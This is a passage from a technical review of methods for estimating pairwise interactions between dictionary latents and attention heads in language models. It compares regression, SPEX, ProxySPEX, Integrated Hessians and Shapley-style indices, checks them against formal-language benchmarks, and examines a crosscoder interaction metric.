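With 160 coalitions, adding pairs improved the ranking in only half of the settings, although the best possible pairwise model cannot have a larger squared error than the best first-order model. The fitted model can do worse because the terms for latents and pairs are uncorrelated only over all coalitions, and in a small sample some combinations of terms hardly vary. For example, two latents may be present together in nearly every sampled coalition, which makes their effects hard to separate. The condition number measures this problem by dividing the variation of the most variable combination by that of the least variable one. Its ideal value is 1, and at 580 the data contain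 almost no information about some combinations.

For those combinations, least squares fits whatever pattern the few informative coalitions happen to show. In symbols, the error of the fitted coefficients is

θ̂ − θ* = Ĝ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σₘ φ(Sₘ) ε(Sₘ)

Here M is the number of coalitions, φ(Sₘ) lists the values of all the terms for coalition Sₘ, and Ĝ is the matrix of their average products in the sample. The residual ε is the part of the network's output that the best pairwise model does not explain. The network always gives the same output for the same coalition, so ε contains only interactions among three or more latents, not measurement noise. Inverting Ĝ divides by how much each combination of terms varies in the sample, so a small ε becomes a large error for any combination that hardly varies. A first-order model avoids most of this problem because it has only 17 coefficients.

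By a standard approximation, fitting p coefficients to random data multiplies the unexplained variance by (M − 1)/(M − p − 1). This factor fits the results closely, since dividing the measured shares by it gives between 0.0042 and 0.0043 in all four rows. By this estimate, interactions among three or more latents account for only about 0.4% of the variance, and more than half of the remaining error at 256 coalitions comes from fitting. Ma and colleagues also advise against treating the fitted residual as a precise estimate, because it still changed by about 21% between 224 and 256 coalitions. The rankings had almost stopped changing by then.

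The same approximation gives a rule for when pairs are worth fitting. With 160 coalitions, a pairwise model has a smaller squared error than a first-order one only if pairs account for about 85% or more of what the first-order model misses. With 256 coalitions, pairs need to account for only about half. Even with 512 fitting coalitions, adding pairs in the steering game raised the error on unseen coalitions in 5 of 14 subject areas, with the largest increase in law.

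With their largest run budget, Ma and colleagues used 1.87 runs per coefficient. At that ratio, 100 latents would need about 9,400 runs per prompt. A penalty on large coefficients, as in the Lasso, allows a fit with fewer runs by setting most coefficients to zero, but the fit must still include every candidate pair.

### Screening before pairing

Discarding unimportant latents first greatly reduces the number of pairs. Choosing 16 of 100 latents by their individual scores leaves 120 pairs instead of 4,950. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), which studies networks of connected devices, computes second derivatives only for the variables with the highest first-order scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using first-order scores to shortlist sparse features and then checking them by ablation, because the scores are reliable only for small changes.

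A shortlist can leave out the interacting pairs that a study is meant to find. Removing single latents from the intact model misses the backups in an OR game, and adding single latents to an empty coalition misses the partners in an AND game. Screening in both directions recovers both kinds of pair and takes only 2K + 2 runs. It still fails if the output is 1 exactly when at least two of four latents are present, because neither removing one latent from the full set nor adding one to the empty set changes the output.

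Averaging each latent's effect over random backgrounds detects all four latents in that case, because each has an average effect of 3/8. But it gives both latents a score of zero in a game whose output is high when exactly one of them is present. Every first-order screen misses some interacting latents in this way, so it makes sense to add a few randomly chosen latents to the shortlist and check whether they interact.

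Hessian-vector products can screen the pairs themselves. One product covers all of a latent's pairs, so 100 products cover all 4,950 pairs at one point. Integrated Hessians with 50 points along its path needs 5,000 products, each taking several times as much compute as a forward pass, so it saves no compute over removing every pair once from the intact model. A Hessian at a single point takes little enough compute for screening, though it can miss interactions that appear only under large changes. *H-Sets* (2026), which studies image classifiers, uses Hessian entries above a threshold to detect interacting pairs but describes them as unsuitable for scoring importance. For latents that feed into a single neuron, *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a metric whose compute requirement grows only linearly with the number of latents.

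Statistics that need no intervention take even less compute, but they do not measure interactions. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores pairs of heads by the mutual information between their attention patterns over 500 examples, but two heads can attend to the same words and still have additive effects on the output. The estimates also seem to have reached their maximum, since nearly all pairs in the first layer of the language model BERT score about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. Any two heads, related or not, would get this score if each had a different pattern on every example.

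### Recovering a few strong interactions

If only a few interactions are strong, it is possible to find them without listing all the candidates. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with Fourier coefficients. Apart from its sign, the Fourier coefficient of a set is the average of v(S) times the product of its members' uᵢ (+1 for present, −1 for absent), so a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its Banzhaf score. Kang and colleagues chose this form over Möbius coefficients, which amplify noise. The algorithm, SPEX, works as follows:

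1. It links all the features to b random on/off switches and runs the model on all 2ᵇ settings of the switches. The outputs reveal only the sums of coefficients within 2ᵇ groups, but if few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain features flipped from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped features. The pattern of sign changes works like an error-correcting code, from which a decoder recovers the members of the set.
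3. It subtracts the recovered coefficients from the groups that contain them. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its group, and the search continues.

For n features, the method needs about C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n runs, where t roughly limits the size of the interactions. Kang and colleagues use C = 3 independent groupings, b = 8, and t = 5. With 100 features, these settings require about 25,500 runs, though *ProxySPEX* gives a rounder figure of 20,000. Kang and colleagues applied the method to inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, and it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods did.

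ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by also assuming that an interaction among many features usually comes with interactions among subsets of those features. *ProxySPEX* tested this on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For the strongest interactions, on average over 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature were also among the strongest. Decision trees suit this structure because they split the data on one feature at a time. The method runs the model on random coalitions and fits a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Standard formulas convert them to any of the indices described earlier.

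The number of runs is α · n · log₂ n for n features, with α between 2 and 8, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. On four datasets of words, sentences and image patches, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a first-order Lasso. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same accuracy, but was only about three times as fast on a small text model and five times as fast on an image-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

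The paper's experiment on internal components used the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking three layers at a time, so each game had 96 heads. The readout was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each game, the researchers ran 5,000 random subsets, which took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU. A full pairwise regression has 4,657 coefficients, almost as many as there were subsets, so ordinary least squares would have been very unstable. The researchers then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by the Lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets, in early, middle and late layers. With so few test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the consistency across layers is better evidence than any one gap. Interactions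 also accounted for more of the fitted variation in later layers, especially interactions within a layer.

The trees do badly when a group of features interacts strongly but its smaller subsets don't. *ProxySPEX* confirms this in simulations with interactions among five features and none among their subsets. The trees have the same problem with the game whose output is high when exactly one of two latents is present, because splitting the data on either latent alone doesn't improve the prediction.

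The trees' scores also remain approximate however many coalitions the experimenter runs. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP adds a correction. The indices are linear, so a pair's score in the real game equals its score in the trees plus its score in the difference between the game and the trees. ProxySHAP computes the tree part exactly and estimates the rest by reusing the same samples. This estimate is less noisy than direct sample reuse because the difference is usually much smaller than the output. The noise still grows with the number of players, and Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30. For larger games, they advise using the trees alone unless the number of runs is very large, above 10,000 in their medium-sized games. In their tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX when there were few runs, and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ,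 a regression method, when there were many.

### When single scores are enough

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that finding the few attention heads on which a skill depends doesn't require modelling interactions between heads. They remove random sets of heads, measure accuracy and fit a first-order Lasso, which treats all interactions as noise. To compare their method with ProxySPEX, they removed the five heads that each method ranked highest for mathematics in Llama-3.1 8B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on math word problems (GSM8K), simple arithmetic and general benchmarks.

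| Method | Heads searched | Runs | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| First-order Lasso | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| First-order Lasso | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

This is a small comparison on one model and one skill. The Lasso searched the whole model, while ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads responsible for most of the damage. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that its developers used for a search of that size. The near-tie could also change with another random seed, since Bair and colleagues elsewhere report an average drop of 52.4 points on GSM8K for their method with 300 runs. The result supports using single scores to find important heads, but it doesn't show whether the heads' effects add or whether either method would score a pair correctly.

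Their other results suggest that the effects don't always add. A one-shot search removes each of the 1,024 heads separately and picks the five with the largest effects. A greedy search removes the most important head, measures all the others again, and repeats this until it has five, which takes 5,120 runs. If effects were additive, both searches would pick the same heads, apart from noise. In the test on producing swear words, removing the greedy search's heads lowered accuracy by 87.5 points, while removing the one-shot search's heads lowered it by 59.9. The heads picked by the Lasso lowered it by 85.4 points, and finding them took 200 runs. The likely reason is that the Lasso removes many heads at once, so it can detect a head whose effect is hidden when its backups are still in place.

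### Choosing a method

For up to about 20 latents, pairwise regression with roughly twice as many runs as coefficients is the simplest choice, and testing it on unseen coalitions shows whether including the pairs improves the predictions. For 100 latents or more, fitting trees takes less compute. It is then worth measuring the strongest pairs directly, which takes 4,000 runs for 50 pairs on 20 backgrounds each. The table gives the compute needed for one prompt, assuming ten backgrounds per pair for permutation sampling, 1.87 runs per coefficient for regression and 50 path points for Integrated Hessians.

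| Method | Runs, 16 latents | Runs, 100 latents | Main use of memory | What it approximates or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact index | 65,536 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | All 2ᴷ outputs | Nothing |
| Every pair in the intact model | 137 | 5,051 | One output per run | All other backgrounds |
| Permutation sampling | 2,400 | 99,000 | One running total per pair | The average over backgrounds |
| Sample reuse | Any number | Any number | One running total per pair | The average over backgrounds, with more noise for larger outputs |
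| Pairwise regression | 256 | 9,400 | A table of runs by coefficients, about 380 MB for 100 latents | Interactions among three or more latents, which become fitting error |
| Screening to 16 latents, then regression | – | About 360 | As for regression with 16 latents | Pairs whose members have low single scores |
| Integrated Hessians | 800 Hessian-vector products | 5,000 Hessian-vector products | The network's intermediate activations | Removal, replaced by curvature along one path |
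| SPEX | 15,000 | 20,000 to 25,500 | All outputs and the recovered coefficients | Weak interactions |
| ProxySPEX | 130 to 510 | 1,300 to 5,300 | The coalitions and the fitted trees | Weak interactions, and strong ones without smaller ones among the same latents |

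## Checking a method against interactions known to exist

An estimator can compute its interaction index almost exactly even if the index ranks the feature pairs badly. Testing the ranking requires a network whose interactions are known, and we don't have a list of the interactions in a trained language model.

A method that satisfies the standard axioms still needs to be tested. *Faith-Shap* describes a family of 11 that can build wind turbines, with a discount for building several at once. If s members take part, the family gains 2s − 2 ln(s + 1), except that a single member gains 3 by running a turbine the family already owns. For any two members, the other nine can form 512 possible backgrounds. The pair's mixed difference is positive on 511 of them and −4.2 on the empty one. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both satisfy all four standard axioms, but Shapley-Taylor gives the pair a score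 of −0.29 and Faith-Shap gives it +0.07.

The axioms also don't constrain how the game is defined, including its baseline and readout, so an index can satisfy all of them even if the game misrepresents the network.

### Networks trained on formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema get around the missing list by training networks on tasks whose rules supply it. The bracket network described earlier belongs to one of three such tasks. In each task, a grammar generates well-formed strings, and a small change to a string produces a counterexample. A network with a single layer of 20 units learns to tell the two apart until it makes no errors on either training or test strings. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that such a network must rely on the rules, so the symbols that the rules link should interact most strongly. The three tasks are:

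- an identity rule, where the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random;
- nested brackets of two types, where each opening bracket must match its closing bracket;
- palindromes, where each symbol in the first half must match its counterpart in the second.

For each symbol, the experimenter ranks all N symbols in the string by their interaction with it, from 0 for the weakest to N − 1 for the strongest. The score is the rank of the correct partner divided by N − 1, averaged over symbols and strings.

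The comparison includes two methods that don't measure a pair's mixed difference. Group Ablation removes both features and records the drop in output, without subtracting the effects of removing each feature alone. Archipelago uses departures from additivity to decide which features to group, but then scores a group by the output when only that group is present. Where the table lists a sampled baseline, the scores are averages over many complete strings, each used in turn as the baseline.

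| Method | Identity, zero baseline | Identity, sampled well-formed | Identity, sampled corrupted | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, other type | Palindromes, sampled well-formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
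| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The choice of baseline affects the results at least as much as the choice of method. With a zero baseline, the network receives a vector that represents no symbol and never appeared in training, and both Shapley indices fell close to chance on brackets. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but only 0.41 on brackets.

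The structure of the game can explain the perfect bracket scores. The best baseline replaces each bracket with the other type, so a coalition produces a well-formed string exactly when it keeps or replaces both brackets of every matching pair. An ideal network would output 1 for well-formed strings and 0 otherwise. With every other bracket in place, the mixed difference would then be 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matching pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for two brackets that don't match each other. After averaging over backgrounds, a matching pair still scores at least twice as high as a non-matching pair under all four coalition indices.

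This calculation also shows that two brackets that don't match interact, because the string is well-formed only if both are right. The grammar therefore gives only the strongest interactions. The benchmark also doesn't test the size of the scores, since a method can rank the pairs perfectly with scores of the wrong size. On the identity rule, a method could get a perfect score by pairing the two most important symbols without measuring any interaction. The sign of Group Ablation is unclear. Its published formula, v(N) − v(N∖{i, j}), gives 0 to matching brackets and 1 to other pairs, which would rank the matching ones last. The reported score of 1.00 implies that the ranking used the opposite sign.

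Integrated Hessians has a particular problem with brackets because its path moves all of them from one type to the other together, so both ends of the path are well-formed strings. The mismatched strings that reveal the interaction lie off the path, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.84 and 1.00. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each have a perfect score on the identity rule with one of the baselines, but neither does well on the two harder tasks. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail is therefore slightly too strong.

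### Agreement with linguistic structure

For larger models, the closest thing to a list of interactions is a linguist's description of the input. Jumelet and Zuidema took the sentence-acceptability model mentioned earlier, a version of RoBERTa, and measured how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and its grammatical parent, such as a subject and its verb. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens, short enough to compute the Shapley indices exactly.

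The results on formal languages were a poor guide to the results on the language model. Group Ablation scored 0.76 when it replaced words with a padding token but only 0.49 when it replaced them with words sampled together from real text, the kind of baseline that had given it a perfect score on palindromes. Integrated Hessians scored 0.58 and 0.52 with its two baselines. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either tests on small formal languages don't predict how a method performs on a language model, or the model relies less on grammatical structure than they expected. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a low score could mean that the method failed or that it described the model correctly.

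Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, and Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, looked for the same kind of agreement in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden ones. Both papers use a version of Shapley-Taylor that covers the whole output vector:

‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖

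Here φ(A) is the output with token A removed, averaged over sampled backgrounds. The score is the length of a vector, so it is never negative and can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. Interactions weaken as the two tokens get further from each other or from the predicted token, so both papers compare only pairs at equal distances.

In the 2025 experiments, two tokens from the same fixed expression interacted more than an average pair in both models. The interaction was strongest in idioms such as "close call", where the words lose their usual meaning, and weaker in expressions such as "near miss", where they keep it. The words in both kinds of expression often occur together, so co-occurrence alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

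The speech results also match existing knowledge. Neighbouring consonants change how a vowel sounds, so a listener needs the context to identify it. In about 20 minutes of recordings, the speech model wav2vec 2.0 showed stronger interactions at boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than at boundaries between two consonants. Interactions were also generally stronger for the more vowel-like consonants, which are produced with a more open mouth.

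The syntax results are much less stable. In 2024, Singhvi and colleagues reported that interactions followed grammatical closeness in BERT but not in GPT-2. The abstract of an earlier workshop paper, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, also links syntax to masked models such as BERT. In 2025, Singhvi and colleagues reported the reverse. The 2024 and 2025 studies used the same two models and the same Wikipedia text, but the 2024 study cut inputs at 50 tokens and the 2025 study at 20. The 2025 paper calls the correlation in GPT-2 strong, although the statistically significant values range only from −0.05 to −0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in ranks. In BERT, the significant correlations have mixed signs.

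Agreement with linguistic structure is evidence that the scores aren't just noise, because the index has no access to the parse tree or the list of idioms. But the scores could still measure the model's interactions incorrectly. Both papers convert the logits to probabilities before computing the index, and as the two-answer example showed, effects that add in logits can interact in probability. An idiom often pushes the probability of the next word close to 1, where the curve from logits to probabilities flattens. Some of the extra interaction within idioms could therefore come from the output scale. Similarly, a high pair score between latents for "not" and "bad" is reassuring, but it would look just as plausible if the method were wrong.

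### A sentiment model with no answer key

The film-review example in *Faith-Shap*, which compares five methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, can be judged only by plausibility. One review begins "I have Never forgot this movie". Faith-Shap gives "never" a score of −0.16, "forgot" −0.25, and the pair +0.82. Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index also rank this pair first. The pair isn't among the 15 strongest scores from Integrated Hessians, where the top three are "this", "in" and "my", each paired with itself.

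In a second review, 13 of the 15 strongest Integrated Hessians scores involve a full stop. *Faith-Shap* highlights one pair of words in each of five reviews. Only one of these pairs, "blown away", also appears in the corresponding Integrated Hessians list, where it ranks seventh.

This doesn't prove that Integrated Hessians is wrong. Its self-terms include each word's own effect, so they don't belong in a ranking of pairs, and BERT may really use full stops. The methods also intervene differently, since the coalition methods delete words while Integrated Hessians moves them gradually towards a baseline.

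The size of the scores is better evidence of a problem. In a third review, "the" paired with itself scores −31.6, and the 15 listed scores add up to about −26. The coalition methods explain a probability, which can't change by more than 1. If Integrated Hessians explained the same output, hundreds of smaller scores would have to cancel almost all of that −26. Adding up the full matrix would show whether they do or whether the numerical integration failed. To test whether the full stops matter, one could delete a full stop and another word, separately and together.

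### A checking procedure for latents

Researchers studying latents can test their code, estimator and number of runs on cases with known answers, even though they can't retrain the language model on a bracket grammar. The easiest case is an artificial game with as many players as the real one. *Faith-Shap* builds such games by adding up products of randomly chosen features. One of its games has 70 features and uses 30 products of up to five features each. The coefficients of the products are Möbius coefficients, so the earlier formulas give the exact score of every pair.

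Suppose that a game with 16 latents contains a pair term of 0.5 for latents 1 and 2, a triple term of 0.6 for latents 3, 4 and 5, and the term x₆ + x₇ − 2x₆x₇, which is 1 when exactly one of latents 6 and 7 is present. All other latents have only single effects. A correct implementation should return these scores:

| Pair | Mixed difference with all latents present | Shapley interaction, Banzhaf, Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians, both entries |
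|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 6 and 7 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This test exposes wrong signs, missing factors and estimators that need more runs. If a method misses the pair of latents 6 and 7, the likely cause is a screen or tree model that relies on single effects. The test needs the triple because least squares exactly recovers any game made only of single and pair terms, as long as the sample determines all the coefficients. Without the triple, the badly conditioned sample of 160 coalitions would look as good as the sample of 256.

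An artificial game bypasses the network, so it can't reveal a mistake in the intervention. To check the intervention, the experimenter can add an artificial neuron to the real model. The neuron uses a direction u, chosen so that latents i and j each add 1 to u·h and the other players add nothing. Such a direction almost always exists for 16 decoder directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. With a zero baseline, the neuron's output, ReLU(u·h(S) − u·h⁰ − 1), is an AND game between i and j. If the experimenter adds half of this output to the readout, the pair's score should rise by 0.5 and no other pair's score should change, apart from sampling error. Any other result suggests that the code removes latents at the wrong token, by the wrong amount or along the wrong direction.

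The opposite check uses a readout without interactions. The experimenter replaces everything after the dictionary's layer with a linear function of the activation, for example one based on the gradient of the real readout, so that the single effects have a realistic size. Every pair should then score zero, as in the affine controls of Ma and colleagues. Non-zero scores can come from an intervention that isn't additive, for instance because the code re-encodes the altered activation and so changes the other latents. They can also come from the estimator. Given a finite sample of an additive game, sample reuse and fitted trees can produce false interactions, while least squares and direct mixed differences don't.

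A linear readout doesn't reveal rounding errors in the model's own output. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding four logits in this range can change their mixed difference by up to 0.25, which is larger than many real pair scores. Computing the final logits in 32 bits avoids this error.

Predicting the output for coalitions that weren't used in the fit reveals overfitting and interactions among larger groups. The useful measure is how much the pair terms reduce the error of a first-order model, because if single latents explain 96% of the variance, a model can predict very well even when its pair scores are useless. If the error is large, more runs help to identify the cause, because overfitting shrinks as the sample grows while the effect of larger groups remains. Low average error under uniform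 sampling is weak evidence that the model is accurate for small changes to the intact network, because only about 0.2% of the coalitions of 16 latents leave out two or fewer.

The strongest pairs need a separate measurement, because selecting the highest of many noisy scores overstates their interactions. If no pair among 16 latents interacts and each score has a standard error of 0.1, the largest of the 120 scores will typically be about 0.28 in absolute value. For each top pair, the experimenter removes the two latents separately and together, on new backgrounds drawn with the index's own weights, and compares the average mixed difference with the original score. Random pairs with similar single effects should go through the same measurement. If the random pairs show equally large mixed differences, the method has found important latents but not unusually strong interactions. For Integrated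 Hessians, this step also identifies pairs whose curvature along the path poorly predicts the effect of removal.

Finally, the whole estimate should be repeated with newly sampled coalitions to see whether the same pairs rank highest. In the review that *Faith-Shap* quotes as "Truly appalling waste of space", the Shapley interaction index ranks "tried" and "watch" first, at −0.37, but that pair is not among the 15 strongest scores for either Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor. The review has about 400 pairs of words, so sampling noise is a likely reason for the disagreement.

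When there are few enough players to compute exact scores, those scores are a better standard than a second sample. For reviews of 15 words, *Faith-Shap* computed each index from all 32,768 coalitions and counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error below 0.001. Estimating Faith-Shap by regression took about 890 runs. Permutation sampling took about 2,800 runs for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index.

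Repeating the measurement detects noise but not a bad baseline, because the near-chance bracket scores would be much the same every time. Two indices, such as the crosscoder metric and Shapley-Taylor, can also agree despite a bad baseline if both depend on it. Measuring the top pairs again with a second baseline, such as latent values from a matched prompt, shows which interactions depend on the choice of baseline.

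## Interactions inside one MLP or attention layer

Coalition methods and second derivatives both treat everything after the dictionary's layer as a single function, so a pair's score combines interactions from all the later layers and doesn't show where they arise. Alternatively, the experimenter can compute the interaction at a single non-linear step that both latents feed into. The input to such a step is usually a sum of contributions from single latents, so the experimenter can subtract any of them and calculate the new input without rerunning the model. However, a local score doesn't show whether the later layers use the result.

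### Two latents at one neuron

Suppose that a crosscoder reconstructs the activation that an MLP layer reads. Latent v has activation u_v and decoder direction d_v, and a neuron reads the activation through its input weights w. The latent's contribution to the neuron's input is

c_v = u_v (w · d_v)

and the neuron outputs ReLU(b + Σ c_v), where b is its bias. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so adding latent j changes the output by an amount between 0 and c_j, whether or not latent i is present. The mixed difference is the gap between two such changes, which gives it an upper limit on every background:

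|Δᵢⱼ| ≤ min(|cᵢ|, |cⱼ|)

The four coalition indices are weighted averages of mixed differences, so the same limit applies to them. For GELU, whose slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, the limit is about 1.26 times as large.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reaches almost the same quantity by way of compact proofs, which are short proofs that a model's loss stays below some bound. The idea is that a good explanation of a model should make such a proof possible without running the model on every input. The derivation has four steps:

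1. By the triangle inequality, the model's loss is at most the error of the crosscoder's reconstruction at the last layer, plus the distance from that reconstruction to the right answer. The second part follows directly from the latents.
2. The reconstruction error at layer l is at most Kˡεˡ⁻¹ + ‖fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹_dec u) − Wˡ_dec u‖. Here fˡ is the layer's function, εˡ⁻¹ is the bound on the error at the previous layer, and Kˡ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference.
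3. To bound the last term without computing every combination of latents, the proof approximates the layer by a sum of functions of single latents, Σ g_v(u_v). The distance ‖fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹_dec u) − Σ g_v(u_v)‖ is the error due to interactions.
4. In an MLP layer, the proof keeps only the dominant latent m at each neuron, the one with the largest |c_v|. The error at that neuron is then |ReLU(b + Σ c_v) − ReLU(b + c_m)|, which is at most the sum of |c_j| over all the other latents.

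Each of the other latents is responsible for one term of that sum. The study multiplies the term by the length of the neuron's output weights w_out and divides it by N, the average size of the activation after the layer. The result is the interaction metric for the dominant latent m and another latent j:

I(m, j) = (‖w_out‖ / N) · |c_j|

Computing it takes time proportional to the number of latents, whereas an exact Shapley-Taylor score for 20 active latents would require evaluating about a million coalitions for every neuron and token.

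### Shared use of a neuron

The metric is an upper bound on the mixed difference, up to a scaling factor, so it can be large even when there is no interaction. In the table, the scaling factor is 1.

| Contributions | Bias | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Mixed difference | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
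| 3 and 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | +2 | 2 |

In the first row, the neuron passes on both contributions unchanged, and the latents' effects add. In the second row, the second latent has no effect alone but suppresses the first. In the third row, the second latent has an effect only when the first is present. The metric is 2 in all three rows because it measures how much two latents share a neuron, which they must do to interact there but can also do without interacting.

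The metric can also miss an interaction, because it scores only pairs that include the dominant latent. Suppose three latents contribute −4, 3 and 3 to a neuron with zero bias. With the first latent present, the other two form an AND game, since the output is ReLU(2) = 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Their mixed difference is +2, but the metric is zero for this pair because the first latent is dominant.

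Interactions at separate neurons can also cancel. For example, two neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and is therefore linear. If two latents contribute 3 and −2 to x, their mixed difference is −2 at each neuron, and the opposite output weights cancel the two. The metric depends on the length of the output weights but not their direction, so it is 2 at each neuron.

An appendix to the study proposes a refinement that computes Shapley-Taylor scores among the few strongest latents at each neuron and uses the simple metric for the rest. With two strong latents, the score is the size of their mixed difference, computed without the bias. This would correctly give 0 and 2 in the first two rows of the table, but 0 instead of 2 in the third, where the bias creates the interaction.

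For studying particular pairs, the exact mixed difference in the intact model is better than either version. The crosscoder in the study has about 20 active latents per token, which form about 190 pairs, and each mixed difference takes four evaluations of a neuron's activation function on known sums. Multiplying each neuron's mixed difference by that neuron's effect on the readout and summing over neurons lets opposite interactions cancel, as they would in the model. The simple metric is more useful as a training penalty because it is differentiable and takes little compute.

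### Training a crosscoder to share neurons less

*Interactions between crosscoder features* runs its main experiments on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 latents and reconstructs activations at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant latent accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The paper then adds a penalty to the training loss of λ times the average |c_j| of the non-dominant latents.

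The penalty raised the dominant latent's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising it further increased the loss, by 20% at a share of 80% (λ = 1,000) and by 25% at a share of 92% (λ = 2,000). The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

To test whether performance depends more on the dominant latent, the researchers removed latents' contributions at each neuron and measured how much of the model's performance survived, which they call fidelity. Fidelity is 1 if the language-modelling loss matches the original model's, and 0 if it matches the loss with all the layer's latents removed. In the second MLP layer, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity at λ = 200, compared with 10% without the penalty. The dominant latent can differ for every neuron and token, so the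 layer still uses many latents.

The penalty reduces fidelity more than the rise in reconstruction loss suggests. At λ = 1,000, reconstruction loss was just 20% higher than without the penalty, but the fidelity of the full reconstruction in the second layer was only half as high. Fidelity also fell with depth, from above 0.9 in the first MLP layer to 0.13 in the last. The latents remained about as easy to describe. When GPT-4o used short descriptions to predict where latents were active, it correctly identified 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

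A small transformer trained on modular addition provides a check of the metric against a known mechanism. Earlier research showed that each of its neurons combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and that the network needs both. A single latent should therefore not be able to dominate a neuron, and the reconstruction loss did rise sharply once the dominant latent's share passed 60%. This supports the metric as a measure of shared use, but doesn't test whether it ranks pairs by their interactions.

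The comparison with Shapley-Taylor has the same limitation, because it uses totals over many latents, and two measures can agree on totals while ranking individual pairs differently. The researchers treated each neuron as a game whose players are the active latents, with the neuron's output as the readout and its output from the bias alone as the baseline. Their GPU code was more than 100 times faster than the standard *shapiq* implementation and agreed with it to within 1%. Under both measures, fidelity changed in a similar pattern when they removed the single and pair contributions of the dominant latent, or those of the other latents. The penalty also shifted the Shapley-Taylor scores from pairs to single latents, which is good evidence that it reduces real interactions.

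### Which latents score highly together

The study also grouped the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters, using a clustering algorithm on their scores in one layer. For each cluster, GPT-4o read descriptions of up to five of its latents and chose which of five new descriptions belonged with them. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The clusters clearly share some meaning, but that may not come from interactions. Two latents can have a positive score only if they are active on the same tokens, and latents active on the same tokens often have related descriptions. The study doesn't report judge accuracy for clusters based on co-activation or on the similarity of decoder directions. A comparison with those clusters would show whether the metric adds anything.

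The highest-scoring pairs are also consistent with shared use. In the crosscoder trained with λ = 1,000, the top pair is a latent for "liked" and one for "loved", and it has the 19th-highest cosine similarity, at 0.90. Latents with similar directions push most neurons the same way, as in the first row of the table, where the metric is 2 and the interaction is zero. In the unpenalised crosscoder, one latent for conflict and plot twists appears in all of the top 20 pairs. A latent that contributes strongly to many neurons would produce this pattern even if it had no special relationship with any of its partners.

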